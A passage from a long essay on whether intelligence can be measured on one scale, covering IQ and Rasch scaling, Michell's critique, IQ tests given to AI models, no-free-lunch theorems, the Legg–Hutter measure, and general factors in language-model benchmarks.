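Suppose Ben has an ability of 1. Ann's odds of success are then 2.72 times Ben's on every item, and would stay so even if everyone else became cleverer. (Chess ratings use much the same formula, with an opponent in place of the item.) This result depends on strong assumptions: a single ability determines the results, all items separate weak from strong test-takers equally sharply, the answer to one item doesn't affect another, and guessing never helps, which is clearly untrue of multiple-choice tests.

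The Woodcock–Johnson tests, which are common in American schools, report a version of this called the W scale. It multiplies Rasch abilities by about 9.1 and sets the average ten-year-old at 500. The multiplier makes the chances easy to remember:

| Person's W score minus the item's | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −20 | 10% |
| −10 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +10 | 75% |
| +20 | 90% |

A W score can show growth that an IQ score can't, because IQ always compares people with others of the same age. The average child has an IQ of 100 at both five and fifteen, but the child's W score rises a great deal between those ages. The W scale also has no built-in top. A machine could have a W score of 900 if it answered items of difficulty 900 correctly half the time.

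Using harder items to extend an IQ scale requires knowing how difficult they are, which publishers estimate from people's answers. If nobody can solve an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. Similarly, a perfect score puts no upper limit on the test-taker's ability, because a higher ability would always make that score more likely. Researchers could extend the scale in stages, using machines that solve some of the hardest items on human tests and some harder ones, but only if the same items are hard for machines and people.

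Even a Rasch scale leaves the spacing of abilities partly a matter of choice. If we write a for e^θ and d for e^b, the formula becomes a/(a + d) and predicts exactly the same answers. On this version, "twice as able" means having twice the odds of answering each item correctly. On the original version, the same two people's abilities differ by 0.69 rather than by a fixed ratio. No set of answers could show which version gives the true amounts of ability.

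Memory span and reaction time avoid this difficulty, because digits and seconds form ratio scales. Someone who can repeat eight digits after hearing them once has twice the span of someone who can repeat four. We make an assumption when we treat the span as an amount of memory. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who raised his span from 7 digits to 79 with about 230 hours of practice. He was a runner and learned to group the digits into running times. His span for letters stayed at about six, so he had acquired a skill with digits rather than eleven times as much memory.

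Jensen favoured reaction time because it has a natural unit. In the simplest task, people press a button as soon as a light comes on, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. Signals travelling from the eye and to the hand take up part of that time, so halving someone's reaction time would not mean they were thinking twice as fast. People with higher IQs are a little faster on average, but the relationship is weak. An electronic sensor can respond to light thousands of times faster than any person without being intelligent.

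### Is ability a quantity?

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks there is a more basic problem than the choice of scale. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he argues that scientists must show that an attribute is a quantity before they can build instruments to measure it, and that psychologists skipped this step. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he calls the field pathological because it accepted the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities without seriously testing it, and then ignored the omission.

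An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, gives the example of prisons, which can be more or less secure. One prison may be more secure than a second because it has a higher wall, and the second more secure than a third because it has better guards. These two differences are of different kinds, so it makes no sense to ask whether one is twice as big as the other. It does make sense to ask this about differences in length, because they are all lengths themselves. Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, said it did not properly measure intelligence and gave only "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for Americans, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

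Michell wants psychologists to test for quantity with the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which uses nothing except comparisons of more and less. Suppose Ann solves item 2 more often than Ben solves item 1, and Ben solves item 3 more often than Cara solves item 2. If a person's ability and an item's easiness add up as lengths do, then

Ann + item 2 > Ben + item 1
Ben + item 3 > Cara + item 2

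Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves Ann + item 3 > Cara + item 1, so Ann must solve item 3 more often than Cara solves item 1. If she reliably doesn't, ability and easiness don't combine as the theory requires.

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept that Michell's arguments apply to older theories of test scores but think they largely don't apply to item response models. Real answers contain error, so a model has to be probabilistic. They also argue that nobody can test the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative separately from the rest of a model.

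Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replies that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. He also finds it odd that the models depend on error. Without error, Ann would solve every item up to her level and none above it, and her results would show only her place in the order. All the information about distances comes from how her chance of success falls as items get harder, and so from the pattern of her errors. This is a good objection, because the Rasch formula assumes a particular pattern, and a different assumption would give different distances.

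Barrett argues in *Barrett View #5* that the harm depends on how much precision people read into a score. A rough order that predicts performance may be enough for choosing between job applicants, but a claim that a gap of two or three points reflects a substantial difference in some trait requires much more than a rough order.

If Michell is right, there is no answer to how many times more intelligent one mind is than another. The "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition would then be like "far more secure". People can have good reason to call one prison far more secure than another, even though security has no unit.

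### IQ tests for machines

Testers began giving IQ tests to chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. According to an article in Scientific American, a psychologist gave ChatGPT the parts of a Wechsler test that work in writing, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. It scored 155 for verbal IQ, but it couldn't work out that the father of Sebastian's children is named Sebastian.

The website TrackingAI, run by the journalist Maxim Lott, repeatedly gives models an online Mensa Norway test with 35 visual puzzles. In early 2024 some models got only six right, about what guessing would produce. According to a Chinese news report, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had answered every puzzle correctly in seven consecutive attempts. TrackingAI assigns an IQ of 151 to a perfect result and 148 to a result with one mistake. Both figures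 are outside the test's stated range, since its own website reports no score above 145 for people. Because 151 is the score for a perfect result, a model that could solve far harder puzzles would get the same score.

The Mensa puzzles are public, so models may have been trained on them. TrackingAI therefore also uses a set that it has never published. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on the unpublished one. Training on the public puzzles may explain the gap, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the unpublished set and Claude 5 Fable 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Leaked answers can't easily explain a 20-point improvement on unpublished puzzles, so the models had become much better at this kind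 of reasoning.

Another site, AI IQ, estimates a model's IQ from AI benchmarks instead of an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains that the site takes the model's results on 12 benchmarks in four areas, converts each to an IQ using a hand-drawn curve, and averages the areas. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136. The site also shows a bell curve of where people would score, but the curve isn't based on a sample of people who took the 12 benchmarks. The site's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, is about 75, although ChatGPT had scored 155 on the verbal test seven months earlier. A machine's results can differ by 80 points depending on which abilities the tester chooses, whereas a person's results on two IQ tests seldom differ by more than 20.

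A LessWrong post, *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, calculates a "Math-IQ" from rarity. About one American every two years gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and about 4.1 million Americans are born each year. That is one in 8 million, equivalent to an IQ of 177. AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026. The calculation assumes that nobody who didn't compete could have done as well, so it probably exaggerates the rarity. The method also stops working once no human can match the AI, as the post notes.

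A more basic problem is whether the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't interpret a model's score as we would a person's without first checking for it. Most of the evidence so far comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people's answers.

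Ability tests may do better, because a puzzle has a right answer and a model can't get it by being agreeable. On the Mensa test, nearly every model solves the first ten puzzles and few solve the last ones, which is roughly the order of difficulty for people. But invariance within the test would not be enough. A high score matters in a person because it goes with other things, such as good examination results, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that psychologists have found this only in humans. A formula that estimates a person's height from the thigh bone would give the wrong height for a kangaroo, and what a test score predicts in people may likewise not hold for models.

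Tests that need no norm sample don't compare the test-taker with people. Lenhard and colleagues mention a reading test that a child passes by reading a text aloud within a set time and with few enough mistakes. A test for a machine can also set a task and a standard in advance. Solving all 35 puzzles is a definite achievement of this kind, and converting it to an IQ of 151 adds only the suggestion that the machine resembles a person with that score.

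## Whether one scale can rank all minds

IQ scores rank people against other people, and there is no agreed scale for ranking a person against a dog, an octopus or a computer. Some critics conclude that "smarter than human" is meaningless. The best-known version of this argument is in Kelly's essay in The Technium.

Kelly thinks the mistake began with biology. Every species alive today has three billion years of successful ancestors, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a human. Yet people used to arrange living things on a ladder with humans near the top, and many still imagine fish turning into reptiles, then mammals, then humans. Kelly prefers a disc-shaped chart, with the earliest life at the centre and all living species around the rim. He argues that if intelligence had a single dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and we have no scientific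 evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in most other ways.

His argument comes to roughly this:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and a mind can have more or less of each.
2. Different minds are strong in different kinds.
3. We have no common unit for weighing one kind against another.
4. So a mind that solves problems we can't solve is different from us, not smarter.

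The premises are plausible, but they show only that some pairs of minds can't be ranked. To show that no machine could be smarter than a human, Kelly also needs the claim that humans will always be better than any machine at something. He makes this claim when he predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". We can understand that prediction only if we know what it would mean for one entity to be better than us at everything we do. "Smarter than human" therefore has at least one clear meaning, even if Kelly is right that nothing will ever fit it.

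### Better at everything

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Suppose a human and two machines take three tests:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine X | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Machine Y | 9 | 9 | 9 |

To get an overall score, we can give the tasks positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The human then scores 5 and Y scores 9, whatever the weights. The score for X is

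9w₁ + 9w₂ + 2w₃ = 9 − 7w₃

which is more than 5 only if w₃ is below 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, X scores 6.7 and beats the human. If the third task has 70% of the weight, X scores 4.1 and loses.

Ranking by total also depends on the units. The totals are 15 for the human, 20 for X and 27 for Y. If the tester squares the scores on the third task, the order on that task stays the same, but the totals become 35, 22 and 99. X now ranks below the human, while Y still ranks above both. Dominance depends only on who did better at each task, so it doesn't require a common unit, and it would hold even if Michell were right that abilities are not quantities.

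Kelly's objection works against anyone who calls X smarter than the human without saying how much each task matters. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only a mind like Y. The definition allows a few exceptions, but the choice of weights still hardly matters. Suppose a machine scores 9 on 99 tasks and 2 on one more, and a human scores 5 on all 100. The human has the higher weighted average only if that one task gets more than 57% of the weight, more than the other 99 combined.

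Dominance leaves most pairs of similar minds unranked. If two minds were equally likely to do better at each task, independently of the other tasks, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time on three tasks but only once in 512 times on ten. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and decide how to count them. A machine that beats people at a hundred board games but can't look after a child wins 100 tasks out of 101 if each game counts separately, but only one domain out of two if the games are grouped together.

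### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the case against a single scale more carefully than Kelly. They imagine someone who lists every type of task, weighs each one, measures a system's performance and combines the results into a number. The formula might be complicated enough that a disastrous failure at something important pulls the whole score down. Even then, they argue, another equally reasonable formula would give a very different result. Using humans as the standard doesn't avoid the problem, because humans do well in only a few environments, and almost any plan we made would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

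They suggest asking how much a mind thinks like us instead of where it is on the scale. A dog's intelligence is fairly familiar. An octopus's is stranger, although an octopus still has to find food and a mate. Artificial intelligence is the strangest so far, and they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, make mistakes of this kind. Researchers can alter a photograph imperceptibly and make the program give it an absurd label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, cited by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't see. Some critics take the mistakes as proof that the programs don't understand what they are labelling. But humans are subject to optical illusions, and people don't conclude from this that humans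 lack general intelligence.

This is a good reason not to judge a machine by one silly error. It gives less support to their prediction that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI systems work differently from brains. A different design leads to different mistakes, but not necessarily to more of them. Suppose a program mislabels one photograph in 10,000 and people mislabel one in 100. People may still correctly label some photographs that the program gets wrong, but the program is better at the task. Dominance must therefore be judged on whole tasks, because otherwise a single mistake could rule it out.

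Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Kelly, expect machines with a mixture of superhuman strengths and serious weaknesses. They consider such machines much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything, but they do not call superintelligence meaningless.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In a December 2025 dispute, LeCun called human intelligence specialised and Hassabis called it extremely general. The Decoder reports that Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it is learning to solve, but by "general" he meant what such a system could learn in theory. People may play chess imperfectly, but he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

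LeCun answered in a 2026 paper with Goldfeder and other colleagues. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's general intelligence to be the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say that humans have neither. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and they argue that even if brains are, people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

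The sliver is certainly tiny. A rule that turns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no must cover 1,024 combinations of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all of them have no pattern, and the only way to learn one of these is to record its result for every combination. A person with a pencil could do that for any of the rules in an afternoon, which supports Hassabis. With a hundred questions, however, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries, and no person or computer could complete it. The limit that Goldfeder and colleagues describe is real, but it applies to machines as well as humans, so it is little help in comparing the two.

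Whether human intelligence is general also has little bearing on superintelligence. Even if humans are specialists, another mind could be better at all our specialities. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun himself says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the name "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because it assumes nothing about the nature of human intelligence.

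### No free lunch

LeCun also told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved the first of these theorems for machine learning in the 1990s, and soon afterwards he and William Macready proved similar results for search. The theorems concern how well a method performs on average over every possible problem.

Suppose each of four days is either sunny or rainy, which gives 16 possible sequences. A forecaster sees the first three days and has to predict the fourth. Whatever the first three days were, two sequences fit them, one ending in sun and the other in rain. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, studying the first three days doesn't help. A forecaster who always predicts the same weather as the day before will be right half the time, and so will one who always predicts a change or one who tosses a coin.

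The same is true of searching for the lowest point in a landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, someone who heads downhill does no better than someone who heads uphill, if both look at the same number of places. In most possible landscapes the heights are a random jumble, so knowing the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next. The result seems absurd because we picture landscapes with hills and valleys.

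*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a scientist who tests several methods on the available data and trusts whichever did best with another who runs the same tests and trusts whichever did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on new data.

These theorems don't make "smarter than human" meaningless, because the same reasoning would make "smarter than a worm" meaningless too. A human learner does no better than a worm or a coin toss when results are averaged over every possible problem. People are still smarter than worms in any ordinary sense, because neither lives in a world where all possible problems are equally common. Wolpert warns against taking the theorems as evidence that we do live in such a world. He concludes from the mathematics that a method performs well to the extent that it fits the problems it is used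 on.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when all search methods perform equally well on average across a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling any of them must produce another problem in the set. A set containing one landscape, for example, must also contain every landscape made by rearranging its heights. Very few sets meet this condition. With four places and two possible heights, there are 16 landscapes and 65,535 ways to choose a set of them, but only 31 of those sets qualify. The set of real landscapes doesn't, because shuffling the heights of the Alps metre by metre would produce spikes unlike any terrain on Earth. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition either.

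*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar argument about machine learning. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all possible data are close to incompressible. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of digits can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Yet the data people care about usually compress well, and the paper argues that neural networks are well suited to data with this kind of structure.

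Wolpert cautions that knowing that real problems have structure doesn't by itself tell us which method to use. In a country with long sunny spells, a forecaster who always expects the weather to change would do worse than a coin toss. But this means that one mind can fit the world much better than another, and the theorems don't limit that fit to the human level.

### Generalists and specialists

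Goldfeder and colleagues also make a simpler argument about resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to lose to a specialist at each task. Kelly compares general minds to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things fairly well and nothing very well.

This is probably right when the generalist and the specialist have the same resources, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans. An Olympic decathlete would lose a sprint to an Olympic sprinter but would still beat almost anyone else at all ten events. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre can use more than five million times as much power. Even if a machine lost most of that power to the inefficiency of being a generalist, it would still have far more for each task than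 a person does.

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI, a "superhuman adaptable intelligence", also involves a comparison with humans. Such a system would learn to outperform people at what they do and would also learn useful tasks that people can't do, but it wouldn't need to have all these skills at once. It might become a better surgeon than any human one month, then forget surgery and become a better lawyer than any human the next. The standard is still dominance, but it applies to what the system can learn rather than what it can already do. If "smarter than human" were meaningless, "superhuman" would probably be meaningless too.

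Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal to measure a system by how quickly it learns new skills also has the problem of weights, since one system might learn languages faster while another learns sports faster. They also leave open what makes a task useful, although usefulness determines which tasks count outside the human range.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

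Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
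| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

One of their environments is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, that guess is right only 32% of the time, while a player who notices the bias and switches to two heads wins 64% of the time. An agent that can learn patterns like this will do well in many environments.

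There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter can't weight them all equally. They give more weight to simple ones, and each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an IQ test question is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58 next, but a sensible person uses the simpler rule of adding 2 and answers 10.

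Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, scores highest. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

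*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the preference for simple environments makes the score depend almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. A mind that could cure every cancer might therefore score only slightly higher than one that was merely good at simple games.

A worse problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single command for "play chess", chess is a very simple environment. Mathematicians usually ignore this, because adding a translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another. But the measure converts lengths into weights, so a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

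Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward at all, then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent scores above 0.999 if it happens to start with the rewarded action and below 0.001 if it doesn't. They also prove that for every agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. On other reference machines AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, scores close to zero.

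These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones they use unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is subjective.

### Why the list of tasks has to be limited

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents would behave differently, as Einstein and a worm would, there is a first moment at which they would choose different actions. We can always describe an environment that gives the maximum reward forever after the worm's choice at that moment and nothing after any other. Einstein does worse than the worm there, so he doesn't dominate it.

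The theorem shows that a definition of superintelligence needs some restriction like Bostrom's "domains of interest", because without one no mind could be better than another in the sense that Y is better than the human. The restriction has to exclude environments that reward worms for being worms. Once we limit the list of environments to tasks that matter to someone, the choice of weights matters much less. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of measures that can give each environment any non-negative weight, and the Legg–Hutter measure is one of them. If Y dominates the human on the chosen list, no measure in this family that uses only that list can rank the human higher.

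People would still disagree about the list. For example, people who think of intelligence as reasoning would leave out gymnastics, which people who care about physical skill would include. A machine that was better at science, languages, business, art and sport would pass on nearly any list, but one that was better only at science and business would pass on some lists and fail on others. Whether to call the second machine a superintelligence would be partly a decision about how to use the word.

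### Strength as a comparison

Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) compares intelligence to strength, a concept with the same difficulties that people nonetheless use without trouble. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother in the sense that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and squeezing a grip meter. This doesn't require some essence of strength that Tyson has more of. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one is better at boxing and the other at lifting. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

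Alexander thinks strength is a useful concept because its different forms tend to go together. People's grip strength in one hand correlates at 0.76 with their grip strength in the other. He compares this with the correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an example of the positive manifold. He says we could fairly drop the word "strength" if strong arms had nothing to do with a strong grip or with winning fights.

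The comparison is less helpful for machines. A crane can lift far more than Tyson but can't box. Different kinds of strength are correlated in people because one body's muscles share the same age, hormones and training. None of this applies to a crane. Finding out whether the abilities of AI systems are correlated requires evidence about those systems. Still, a robot that could outlift, outbox and outwrestle Tyson would be stronger than him, even if these abilities were uncorrelated across other robots.

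Alexander also uses strength to explain how an intelligence explosion could make sense without a precise scale. In his example, a box of steroids has a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. Opening the lid takes only one sort of strength, and we can predict what will happen without measuring strength in general. I. J. Good's explosion similarly starts in a single domain, with machines that are better than people at designing machines. Kelly expects progress in AI to produce a growing variety of minds, like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, rather than ever greater intelligence. Machines that were very good at designing machines could produce both greater variety and greater intelligence.

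## The general factor in language models

Developers have run hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), so researchers can test whether the abilities of machines are correlated. Researchers treat the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as mental tests, then look for a positive manifold and a general factor, as psychologists do with people.

### Models in place of people

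*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many were slight variants of other models, so the main analysis included only 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

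The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. None of the tests was spatial, and a narrow set of tests usually produces a larger general factor. Some tests also had more than a thousand questions, which left little measurement error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability". They left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise a model picked up in training. They couldn't settle this with their data because none of the 12 tests was a good measure of fluid intelligence.

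Later studies found even larger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used results from July 2026 for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings. The first principal component, a close relative of the g factor, accounted for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools, so the correlations extend beyond exam questions.

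Zhu also left out each of those four benchmarks in turn and tried to predict it from the other eleven. A model's average score explained 77% of the variance, and a set of three factors explained 81%. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them. (The three factors lost their advantage under some other prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.)

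Researchers disagree about the number of factors, partly because they use different rules for deciding which to keep. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used three factors to describe 29 models, and Zhu cites a study of 60 models that found eight. The three factors correlated with one another, as Thurstone's did in people, so a hierarchy with a general factor at the top might fit both results.

A general factor in one set of benchmarks may not extend to a different kind of task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, and the scores were almost unrelated to the models' averages on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models generally did better on text than on images, whereas people averaged 81% on the picture puzzles and about 44% on a text version. The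 ten models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. Newer models have solved every visual puzzle on the Mensa Norway test, so the weakness on images may already have shrunk.

### Did the factor weaken?

Krakauer (2026) asks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor has changed over time. He assembled scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, coding, science and two levels of mathematics. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

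He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, with some better at difficult reasoning and others at recalling knowledge.

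Four models are far too few to show this. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always lie fairly close to some line. The 64% is barely above that. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in this period, and his tests against randomly shuffled scores didn't confirm one in any earlier period either.

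He has somewhat better evidence of an earlier decline. Across all five benchmarks together, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. But when he used four benchmarks and added models one at a time to a single sample, the share never fell below 90%. Zhu's much larger sample includes many reasoning models and still has one dominant factor.

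Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs between areas, but the method almost guarantees correlations that are negative on average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern may still be informative, because hard mathematics stayed positively correlated with hard science, as did school arithmetic with coding.

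### A general factor without a general ability

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, the older children would be better at reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball. These skills would correlate strongly across the school even if they were uncorrelated among children of the same age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children with others of their own age. Most samples of language models have the same problem because they mix old models with new ones.

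Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on his core benchmarks. Suppose that release date explains 60% of the variance on each of five benchmarks and that the scores are otherwise unrelated. Every pair of benchmarks would then correlate at 0.6, and the first component would explain

(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68%

of the variance. This is more than g explains in people, although the only thing these imaginary benchmarks share is that newer models do better on them.

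Progress over time doesn't explain the whole factor. When Krakauer removed the trend from each benchmark, every correlation remained positive and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. After Zhu made a similar adjustment, the leading factor's share of the common variance (the part that benchmarks share) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on that drop includes zero.

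Models from the same month can also resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with a single ability. Their developers train them on much of the same internet text and try to improve on all the benchmarks that customers look at. A laboratory with a large budget can buy better mathematics problems, code and legal examples, and its model will then do well in all three subjects. This resembles Thomson's explanation of g, in which a general factor emerges from thousands of separate elements.

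### Separating size from ability

Large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, though the gains shrank as models grew. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, investigated whether the factor reflects anything more than model size. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

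Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 kinds of problem, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its size and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. This lowered the average correlation between problems from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that were good for their size at one kind of problem still tended to be good for their size at others, about as consistently as people are across mental tests.

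Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, each of which influences the scores. Three main factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and Kearns concluded that the general factor was best explained as a stand-in for size. But the analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top. Rescaling alone, with no information about size, gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the leading factor's share from about 75% to 92%. A general factor's share of the variance evidently depends a good deal on how researchers scale the scores.

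The new statistical model also predicted results on problems that Kearns had held back, and it beat a rival method on 12 of 19. The average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Whether to control for model size depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a small model that is good at logic will also be good at detecting sarcasm should compare it with other small models. But if the question is what will happen as laboratories build larger models, size should be left in, because its effect on many abilities is what the researcher wants to measure. Computing power and training data come much closer to explaining the general factor in language models than any known property of the brain comes to explaining g, even though they aren't themselves abilities.

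### Rising together from different levels

On the benchmarks researchers have studied, a model that is better than another at one thing is usually better at most things. These correlations are some evidence against the expectation that machines will improve in only a few areas. If this continues, progress should bring machines closer to outperforming people across a wide range of tasks.

But a correlation describes how models compare with one another, not with people. If each new model scored five points higher than the last in both chemistry and spatial reasoning, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, yet all the models could be far better than people at chemistry and far worse at spatial reasoning. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with the strange mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict.

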